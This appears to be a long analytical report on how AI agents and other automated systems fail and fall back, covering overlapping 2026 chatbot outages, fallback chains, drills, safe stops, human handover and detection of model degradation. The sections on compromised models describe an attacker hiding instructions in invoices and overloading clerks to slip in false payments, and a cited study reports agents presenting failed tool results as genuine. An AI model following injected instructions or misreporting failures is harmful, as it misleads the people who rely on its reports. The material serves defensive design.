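Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The table combines times and causes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | By 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
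| Grok | 13:30 | After about three and a half hours for some services | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | Fix at about 15:17, then more errors later | A routing error |

The Claude and Grok outages may be linked. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, apologized to its "compute partners" as well as its users. Anthropic, one such partner, rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, according to the technology site ITPro. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month, citing Bloomberg. A failure there could explain why the two services went down within minutes of each other, but Anthropic did not name the infrastructure that had failed.

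The explanations that include ChatGPT are more speculative. Some users suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Others blamed a region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no such incident in Azure's public history. Xinhua concluded that there was no public confirmation of a common cause for the three outages.

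On 3 September, ChatGPT and Claude were down together for at least 34 minutes, longer than the companies' own reliability figures would predict if their outages were independent. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days and Claude's website 99.4%. Independent outages would be expected to overlap for about 0.36% × 0.6% of that period, or less than three minutes.

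But independent outages rarely overlap, and when they do, the overlap may last half an hour. One overlap of 34 minutes every three years would give the same average of just under three minutes a quarter, so chance could explain this one. It is also unfair to calculate the odds of a coincidence only after noticing it. Grok's outage makes pure chance less likely, though the Memphis failure may explain both Grok's outage and Claude's.

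Ticong (2026) rightly pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little good when several services fail at once, but a second provider could still have helped many agents that morning. OpenAI's incident notice listed ChatGPT and Codex, so an agent that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may have found it working. Google did not confirm a Gemini outage, although some users reported problems.

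A second model from Anthropic would have been a worse choice, because Notebookcheck reports that both permitted substitutes for Fable 5.1 failed along with it. The site recommends a small model on the user's own hardware as the most dependable backup, which is weaker but doesn't need anyone else's data center.

### Amazon's advice to agent developers

AWS now tells agent developers to do much of what Gabrielson advises against in its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of recommendations for agents. Gabrielson often prefers returning an error, but the collection's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* lists having no fallback for a failed tool as a common mistake, because the agent then has to return an error or stop.

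The Lens recommends a chain of fallbacks instead. Under AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, the system replaces a failed tool with an equivalent one, then falls back to a reduced service and finally to a person. It replaces a failed model with another model, and a team of agents with a single agent that can do less. AWS tells developers to design the chain for each capability rather than copy a template, and to tell users when quality drops.

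The payables agent's chain for reading invoices might go from one model to another and then to a clerk. A supplier's question about an invoice could go to a template that ordinary code fills in from the ledger, then to a fixed reply. The chain for sending payments should be much shorter, with the gate holding the payment and a clerk taking over.

Some of the disagreement is about words. If a second model handles half the work every day, switching to it is failover by Gabrielson's definition, but part of a "fallback chain" in the Lens. The circumstances also differ. Gabrielson's colleagues can rebuild their own systems, and many of their callers are programs that can retry. Agent developers usually rent their models, and nobody may be around to deal with an error overnight.

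The use of reduced modes of operation remains disputed. For example, a single agent that takes over only when a team of agents fails will rarely run, and the conditions under which it runs are hard for developers to reproduce. They will probably discover any bug in it during an outage.

*REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, part of AWS's general advice on cloud software, tells developers to keep a service's core function running with old data, other data or no data. But it also says that "fallback strategies should be avoided" in general, and links to Gabrielson's essay. It offers a useful test for exceptions, which is that the path software takes after a failure should be much simpler than the normal one.

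Querying an overloaded database did not meet this standard, but leaving the shipping speed off a page would have. Putting an invoice in a clerk's queue is also simple enough. A second agent with its own prompts and tools is as complicated as the first, so a company that wants one should use it every day.

### When the model may be compromised

Gabrielson's alternatives are meant for components that stop, slow down or return errors, and they can make things worse if an attacker controls one of the models. In a payables system that divides invoices evenly between two models, the attacker would process half of them. Running both models on every invoice and choosing an answer at random would be no better, because the system would still accept about half of the attacker's false account numbers.

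Requiring the models to agree is safer. If a payment goes ahead only when both models read the same account and amount, an attacker who controls one model can block payments but can't redirect them. The protection fails if both read the same invoice and follow the same instruction hidden in it, which is another common-cause failure. Once operators suspect that a model is compromised, they still have to take it out of service.

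They need a stop mechanism for that, however seldom they use it, and everything Gabrielson says about hidden bugs applies to that mechanism too. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration change disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI, engineers reversed the change by about 2:50 a.m. Pacific time, but a bug in the deployment system kept them from properly blocking the bad configuration. An automatic deployment then reapplied it, causing a second disruption from about 4:24 to 4:58 a.m. Similarly, the payables company could revoke a compromised agent's credentials at 2 p.m., only for a nightly maintenance job to issue new ones.

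The rarely used code cannot be removed here, but Gabrielson allows for essential fallbacks and says that Amazon exercises them in production as often as possible. Even the five-minute pass needs this exercise, because if every renewal arrives on time, nobody will notice if the gate stops checking expiry dates. The monitor should skip a renewal once a day and confirm that the gate refuses a harmless test request.

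### Fallback drills

In a drill, engineers deliberately cause a failure and watch what happens, a technique called fault injection or chaos engineering. AWS recommends quarterly drills for agents, in systems separate from production. That is far less often than Gabrielson recommends, so bugs can go unnoticed for longer.

Suppose a stop mechanism breaks twice a year on average, at random times, and every test finds any fault and leads to an immediate repair. If *x* is the average number of breaks between tests, the mechanism is broken for a fraction 1 − (1 − *e*^(−*x*))/*x* of the time. With quarterly tests, *x* is 0.5 and the mechanism is broken about 21% of the time. Weekly tests reduce this to about 2%, and daily tests to 0.3%.

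Not every drill belongs in production, and the payables company could divide them as follows.

| Failure | Where and how often | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The gate receives drafts with altered account numbers | Test system, after every change | The gate rejects all of them |
| The main model and the ledger fail together | Test system, monthly | Payments stay on hold and a clerk gets an alert |
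| The main model's provider becomes unreachable | Production, weekly | Every invoice reaches the other model or a clerk, and no supplier gets paid twice |
| The agent's pass expires | Production, daily | The gate refuses a test request |
| An operator stops a payment run | Production, monthly, with $1 payments between the company's own accounts | The bank cancels the waiting payments before its deadline, and the agent still has no credentials the next morning |

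The second drill is included because AWS warns that recovery mechanisms can work separately but fail in combination. The last drill needs the real bank because a test system can't show how long the bank takes to cancel a payment.

Drills in production can cause outages. The company should start with one agent, at a time when clerks are available and few invoices are due, and have a quick way to end the drill. Eventually it has to switch all its agents to the second provider at once, because a drill with one agent may not reveal problems that appear only when they all switch. Amazon's database, for example, could probably have handled one broken cache.

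## Whether stopping is safe and a person can take over in time

A drill can show whether an agent stops on command, but not whether stopping is the right response. The argument for denying every action depends on inaction doing little harm. The four camps disagree partly because they are considering different systems.

### A train, a reactor and an aircraft

A train that stops at a red signal can stand there for hours. The brakes hold without further decisions from anyone, and the signals behind the train keep others away. (There are exceptions. A train on fire in a tunnel should usually try to get out before it stops.)

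A nuclear reactor also shuts down within seconds, when control rods enter the core and end the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying, and just after shutdown it gives off about 6% of the heat the reactor produced at full power. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is 180 megawatts, falling to about 30 after an hour and 13 after a day, so cooling has to continue. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

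An airliner at cruising altitude cannot stop. Its nearest safe state is on a runway, perhaps three hours away, and a pilot or a computer has to fly it there.

Whether stopping is an adequate fallback depends on how long the system can stay stopped before serious harm begins and how long a replacement needs to take over.

| System | What continues after it stops | Time before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
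| Train at a red signal | Very little | Hours |
| Reactor after shutdown | Heat from decay | Hours at most without cooling |
| Airliner in flight | The flight itself | Seconds to minutes without control |
| Driverless taxi in a traffic lane | Traffic behind it, including ambulances | Minutes |
| Payables agent | Due dates | A day or more for most invoices |

### What counts as a safe stop for a car

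J3016, SAE International's standard defining the levels of driving automation, uses the term **minimal risk condition** for the stable, stopped condition a self-driving car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish a trip. It uses "fallback" for the response to a failure, or to leaving the conditions the system can handle. Either a person takes over the driving or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, or the automated system brings it to that condition itself. At level 3 the car may rely on a person who is ready to take over, but at levels 4 and 5 the system must perform the fallback itself.

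A car can meet the definition of a "minimal risk condition" without minimising risk. The January version of *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defined a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". The June version requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. This is more realistic, because a car that stops in a dark traffic lane may have avoided one crash and made another more likely. Both versions cover only collisions, so a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything can satisfy them.

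The first global rules for fully automated vehicles leave much of this open. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service, and show that the automated system drives at least as well as a competent human.

The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the stopped state. According to a proposed guidance text summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they specify when a vehicle has to reach this state, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under the proposed text, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, and these locations pose very different risks to the driver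 behind.

While the rules were in draft, SAE proposed two clarifications to the accompanying guidance. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches the required condition in an unsafe place, and that the rules do not define an unsafe place. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would make clear that a vehicle leaving the conditions it can handle must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

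A UN official told AFP that he expected the UN's rules for self-driving cars to enter into force in January 2027 for countries in its 1958 agreement on vehicle approval, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation for that agreement on 28 July and gave the agreement's members six months to object, so UN News' estimate of about a month was too early for those countries. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement, and an identical set of rules falls under a second agreement.

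### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages. This time, cars all over the affected area sent requests at once.

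Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing with California's utilities commission. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

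The number of cars that stopped is less clear than some reports suggest. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. It counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., which makes an average of nearly two stops per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure must refer to stops, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's entire San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

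More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops away from dark signals, some caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation requests.

Even a small share of long stops caused harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and found a disabled Waymo in its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. In another incident, a Waymo delayed a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

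The hotline, also a human fallback, failed under the same load. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Reports about Waymo's cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended rides, because the suspension did not clear the cars from the streets.

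SFMTA warns that the city's records, which are kept to run emergency services rather than to study robotaxis, can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. But the delayed ambulance alone shows that a stop can be safe for the car and dangerous for someone else. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

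Waymo's main changes reduce the need for human help. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that cars with this information don't need to ask about dark signals at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check when a car misjudges an intersection. SFCTA adds that Waymo increased training for its hotline staff and began sorting problems by priority, but that the company declined to tell the city how many cars each remote employee supports.

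### Leaving the freeway but staying in the city

A system that can't be trusted with one part of its job may still be able to do the rest. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV said the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and fixes made after similar incidents in May.

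After a California DMV restriction, Waymo paused commercial freeway rides in the state and in its other markets, but continued to carry passengers on city streets. It also planned to continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

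This kind of partial fallback is attractive because the boundary is easy to enforce. Ordinary software can tell from a map whether a road is a freeway, without relying on the model to judge its own ability. But the model's problems may not follow the same boundary, since city streets also have construction zones. Lower speeds make mistakes there less dangerous, but Waymo still has to show that its cars can handle construction zones on city streets.

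If its agent began to misread foreign invoices, the payables company could similarly send those to clerks. It could let the agent continue with domestic invoices, but only after checking a sample of them for the same error.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

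Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its handling of the accident and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to their reports, published together in January 2024, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to get out of traffic. It would have stayed where it was after a frontal impact.

A camera captured the woman's legs while she was under the car, but the software did not identify or track her as a person. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

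The fallback therefore carried out the wrong plan correctly. Pulling over was reasonable for the accident the software believed had happened, and dreadful for the one that had. The two possible responses looked like this:

| What has happened | If the car stays put | If the car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| A side impact, with nobody near the car | It blocks a lane | It clears the lane |
| A person is under the car | It avoids dragging the person | It may cause severe injuries |

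Suppose dragging a person under the car is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Then pulling over is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. Just after a collision that the software can't fully interpret, it can hardly establish that the chance is that low. Staying put is justified with much less information about what happened.

A car should not always stay put, because a car that did so delayed the ambulance in San Francisco. After a collision, the car could wait while a remote employee looks at the camera images, provided somebody answers quickly. Designers should decide before an accident whether, if nobody answers, they would rather risk the car staying when it should move or moving when it should stay.

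### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting outside the cockpit, so two surprised co-pilots had to fly by hand at night. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

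According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilot at the controls raised the nose after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings became valid again after about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the problem either.

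The pilots also lost stall protection when they had to take over. In normal operation, the A330's computers keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft, but without reliable airspeeds they switched to a mode that lacked this protection. According to the BEA, the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The stall warning was confusing too. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but later stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the alarm.

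Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the accident doesn't prove that people are useless as a fallback. But the designers had relied on pilots to diagnose a rare failure within a minute or two, with fewer protections than usual and little practice. They had no obvious alternative, since the aircraft couldn't stop in midair.

### What a person needs to take over

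A human fallback needs more than somebody being present. The flight had two pilots at the controls, and Waymo had staff on duty all day.

A person taking over needs most of the time to understand the situation. Lowering the nose takes a second, but the Air France crew first had to recognize the stall. A clerk can reject a payment with one click but may need ten minutes to find out whether the supplier really changed its bank account. Counting only the time for the click can make an unsafe handover look safe.

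It is harder to ensure that a person is paying attention than that one is present, because people stop watching closely when a system almost never fails. Waymo avoids this problem by not asking its remote staff to monitor cars. The company explained in a February 2026 letter (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) that employees respond to individual requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. But they start each request without knowing what happened before it.

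Remote employees can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote employee gave it incorrect information. Waymo emphasizes that its cars can reject unsafe advice. Human answers also need a check, at least where the answer could do serious harm.

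As automation improves, people get less practice because they do less of the work themselves. Airlines can train pilots in a simulator. Clerks whose invoices are usually handled by an agent can practice on real ones, which is cheaper and probably better. If the company gives them 5% of the invoices to process every week, they will still know the accounting system when the agent fails.

One person can help only a limited number of systems at once. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote employees on duty worldwide and more than 3,000 cars, or about one employee for every 43 cars. That is enough if the cars need help at different times.

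In a hypothetical city with close to the same ratio, 20 remote employees serve 800 cars. Each request takes half a minute, so the employees can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each car needs help once an hour, which produces about 13 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait.

Suppose the traffic lights then fail, and each car requests help after every five minutes of driving. With immediate answers, the cars would send 145 requests a minute, but the employees can still answer only 40. Each of the 800 cars therefore gets an answer once every 20 minutes. In that time it drives for five minutes, spends half a minute on the request and waits in the queue for 14.5 minutes. About 580 cars are waiting at any moment.

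| Staffing and requests | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 employees, a request after every 5 minutes of driving | 14.5 minutes | 580 |
| 40 employees, the same requests | 4.5 minutes | 360 |
| 20 employees, a request after every 30 minutes of driving | Close to zero | Very few |

Doubling the staff helps less than reducing how often the cars request help. Even 70 employees could answer only 140 requests a minute, slightly fewer than the cars would send. The real jam in San Francisco was much milder, partly because, as Waymo told Markey, its cars resolve most requests themselves before an employee answers. But the mechanism is the same: a company that staffs its human fallback for average demand will have too few people when a failure affects every car.

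### What regulators and security agencies ask for

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has enough remote staff, because the companies don't publish the figures. Markey's office asked seven developers of automated vehicles how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued after the blackout that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

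SFMTA is more specific. It wants California to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises with the city to test them. It also wants companies to disclose the number, duration and location of stoppages to local authorities on request. These demands are sensible, since a plan that works for 100 cars may fail for 1,000.

Official advice for factories, power plants and water systems deals more with cases where simply stopping is not an option. In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety decisions and advise against leaving them to language models. They ask operators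 to plan for AI to fail without disrupting critical processes, and to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

Cooling a reactor or keeping water pressure steady would otherwise depend on a person who hasn't done the job by hand for years. The guidance does not set staffing levels or a maximum response time, so each plant has to work those out for itself.

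Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but they can choose another method. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The developer still has to determine whether the system has a safe state and what it is.

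These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the payables company can't rely on the Act for guidance on designing a fallback.

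### How a software agent should stop and hand over

Software agents, like cars, need good places to stop. Suppose the payables agent is moving 5,000 supplier records from an old accounting system to a new one, deleting each original after copying it. If it stops after 2,000, neither system has a complete list, and the clerks who take over may pay some suppliers from the wrong one. It would be better to copy everything, check the result and then switch systems in a single step. The company could then interrupt the agent at almost any moment and still have one complete set of records.

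The Cruise accident is a reason to prefer holding payments to reversing them. A program can hold a payment whenever something may be wrong. To reverse payments, it must also identify which ones were wrong, and the failure may have corrupted the information it needs to do that. If it picks the wrong ones, it will take money back from honest suppliers.

Clerks who take over should keep using the gate, even in an emergency. Paying suppliers directly through the bank's website would remove the checks for confirmed accounts and duplicate payments while tired people do unfamiliar work, much as the Air France pilots lost their protection against stalling. If the gate has failed too, a second clerk should check every payment.

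The company also has to calculate how much work the clerks can do. Suppose the agent normally handles 400 invoices a day and sends 20 difficult ones to three clerks. Each invoice takes a clerk about six minutes, so the clerks spend two hours a day on them. When the agent stops, all 400 invoices need 40 hours of work a day, but the clerks have only 24 hours between them. They can process 240 invoices, so the backlog grows by 160 a day and reaches 800 after a working week.

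That may be acceptable for a few days if the clerks start with the invoices that are due soonest. For longer failures, the company needs more people or a way to reduce the number of questions. Waymo's staff can now tell its cars once that a whole region has lost power. Similarly, a clerk who finds out that a supplier has changed its invoice format could settle 60 held invoices with one decision. This is riskier if the change is a new bank account, because one wrong decision would redirect 60 payments.

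### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is how much time a person has to take over. Pilots had minutes and a car in traffic may have seconds, but most invoices can wait a day. A human fallback that would be hopeless in an aircraft may therefore work quite well in an office. Refusing to pay an invoice also doesn't create a hazard the way stopping a car in traffic can, although an agent that stops while it has a file or database locked can block other people's work.

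Waymo's blackout and the Air France accident are good evidence about handovers and queues, but not about how often an agent's model will fail, because neither began with an untrusted learned model. Waymo's cars were waiting for confirmation, as their designers intended, and the A330's autopilot contained no such model.

None of these accidents involved an attacker either. Someone who controls an agent's model could send clerks hundreds of plausible questions, wait until they are overloaded and then slip in a false invoice. A company therefore needs a rule that clerks never shorten the check on a new bank account because the queue is long.

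The clerk may have worse information than the Air France pilots had. Their instruments for altitude and the angle of the nose still worked, because these did not depend on the blocked probes. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has nothing independent to check it against. The handover screen should show the original invoice and the ledger entry, with the agent's summary beside them or left out.

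Some software agents, like an aircraft in flight, can't safely stop partway through a task. Suppose a trading agent buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell a matching contract that protects against a fall in price. If it stops between the two trades, a 5% fall would cost the company $500,000, and the price could fall before anyone has read the agent's notes. Denying every further action would leave the company exposed to that loss. A small program with its own market data should complete the protective trade or sell the shares, within fixed limits, and only then call a person.

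## Whether the system can tell that its model has failed

A fallback, such as a small program that closes out a half-finished trade, can help only if something starts it in time. An outage is easy to detect because the model stops responding. But a decline in the quality of its answers can go unnoticed for weeks, and a compromised model may behave normally until it does harm.

### Outages: timeouts and circuit breakers

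A timeout is the longest the software waits for an answer before treating the call as failed. A long timeout lets stuck calls hold memory and connections that other work needs, but a short one cuts off good answers that are slow, especially from models that reason for minutes before replying. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* recommends a short timeout that still lets most calls succeed.

After several timeouts, calling the model again immediately is unlikely to help. A circuit breaker is code that counts recent failures and blocks calls when there are too many. A closed breaker, like a closed electrical circuit, lets every call through to the model. When failures pass a threshold, the breaker opens and rejects calls immediately, so the agent can go straight to its fallback. After a set wait, it becomes half-open and allows a few trial calls. In Microsoft's version, it closes again if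 they all succeed and reopens if any fails.

AWS gives example thresholds for agents, and Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* lists the defaults of a widely used Java library.

| | AWS's example | Resilience4j's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| The breaker opens after | Errors on 50% of calls within 60 seconds, or 5 timeouts in a row | Errors on 50% of the last 100 calls |
| Wait before a trial | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
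| Number of trial calls | Not specified | 10 |

Defaults that suit a busy website can be too slow for an agent. A payables agent that calls its model 150 times an hour takes 20 minutes to record the 50 failures that open Resilience4j's breaker. Just after a restart it takes 40 minutes, because the library doesn't calculate a failure rate until it has recorded 100 calls. Under AWS's rule of five timeouts in a row, with a 30-second timeout, the same agent would switch to its fallback within about three minutes.

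Each model needs its own circuit breaker. Microsoft warns that if several independent providers share a breaker, failures at one can block calls to another that works. The payables agent's trial calls should use a harmless question with a known answer, never the next payment in the queue.

A breaker of this kind counts only errors and slow calls, so it misses empty refusals and fluent wrong answers.

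### How Anthropic missed a decline in its own models

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first, a routing error, began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. By then, a second bug was putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and a third, in a compiler, was sometimes discarding the most probable next word. Anthropic began to deploy a fix for the routing error on 4 September, a month after the error began.

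Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

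A customer's own tests might have missed the routing error as well. When it affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 100 questions would have sent fewer than one to the wrong servers on average. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. One company's tests could therefore have looked normal for weeks while another company kept getting bad answers.

Similar complaints in spring 2026 had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the coding tool's default reasoning effort. A bug released on 26 March kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. The bug passed human and automated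 reviews and several kinds of test, and the instruction passed weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of evaluations revealed that the instruction caused a 3% drop.

None of these changes affected Anthropic's API. A check on the model alone would have found nothing wrong, so a company has to test the whole agent, including its prompts and memory.

Providers sometimes announce a decline in model performance while it is happening. OpenAI's notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (27 October 2026) listed three affected API services but gave no cause at first. An operator who reads such a notice can open the circuit breaker manually, an option Microsoft recommends building in.

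### Measuring a decline

The plainest method is a fixed set of test questions, such as 100 old invoices that clerks have already checked. If the agent normally reads 90% of them correctly, chance alone typically moves the score by about three points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03. A test this small can't reliably detect a three-point drop. With 900 invoices, the typical variation would be one point. (Using the same invoices every time reduces it further, because their difficulty doesn't change.)

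Monitoring output statistics is much cheaper because it doesn't require checking whether the answers are right. Before producing each token (a word or part of one), a language model assigns a probability to every candidate. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares the average of ten new samples with that of ten old ones. It then repeatedly shuffles all twenty into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the old and new samples do, the model has probably changed.

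In tests on five small open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of additional training. Running it hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the algebra test, but the margins of error overlap. Also, only 23% of the model services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal the probabilities it needs.

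*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need them. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At a low temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices less random, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input sometimes produces one of the two tokens and sometimes the other.

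A tie is sensitive because a token's share of the output is proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the model's score for the token and *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05, that token becomes *e*^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other. On a prompt with a clear favorite, the same update would have no visible effect. To find border inputs, the researchers sent random prompts three times each and kept those that produced different answers. On most of the commercial services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

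Both methods detect changes in the model, whether or not they make it worse. A safety update, a cheaper compressed version or a repaired bug could set off the alarm. Changes seem rare enough that a company could rerun its full invoice test after each one. In more than four months of hourly checks, the 2025 study found 2.2 likely changes a year per service at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes.

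A company can compare its model with a reference model on live invoices, before anyone knows the right answers. If the two models read 400 invoices a day and normally disagree on 2%, the company should expect about eight disagreements a day. Chance would rarely produce more than 16, so 24 would be worth investigating. A clerk then has to check the invoices to find out which model has become worse. But if a faulty scanner causes both models to make the same errors, the number of disagreements may not rise.

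### Why the agent's own report is not enough

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested whether agents report trouble in the tool results they read. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, all now old. The agents received 30 routine requests, such as looking up a user's profile. Singh's software replaced each tool's result with an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a record missing nearly all its fields. Every result still carried status code 200, which signals success.

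In 396 usable runs with a neutral system prompt, the agents acknowledged a technical failure 43.2% of the time and treated the broken result as real 56.6% of the time, typically by reporting that there was no data. An agent could therefore tell a supplier that the company has no record of its invoice when the ledger is down.

Singh classes these answers as fabrication, which is a little harsh for the empty lists. A working database also returns an empty list when it has no matching record, so the agent may have had no way to tell that the database had failed. The agents usually treated error codes and damaged records as real results too, which is harder to excuse.

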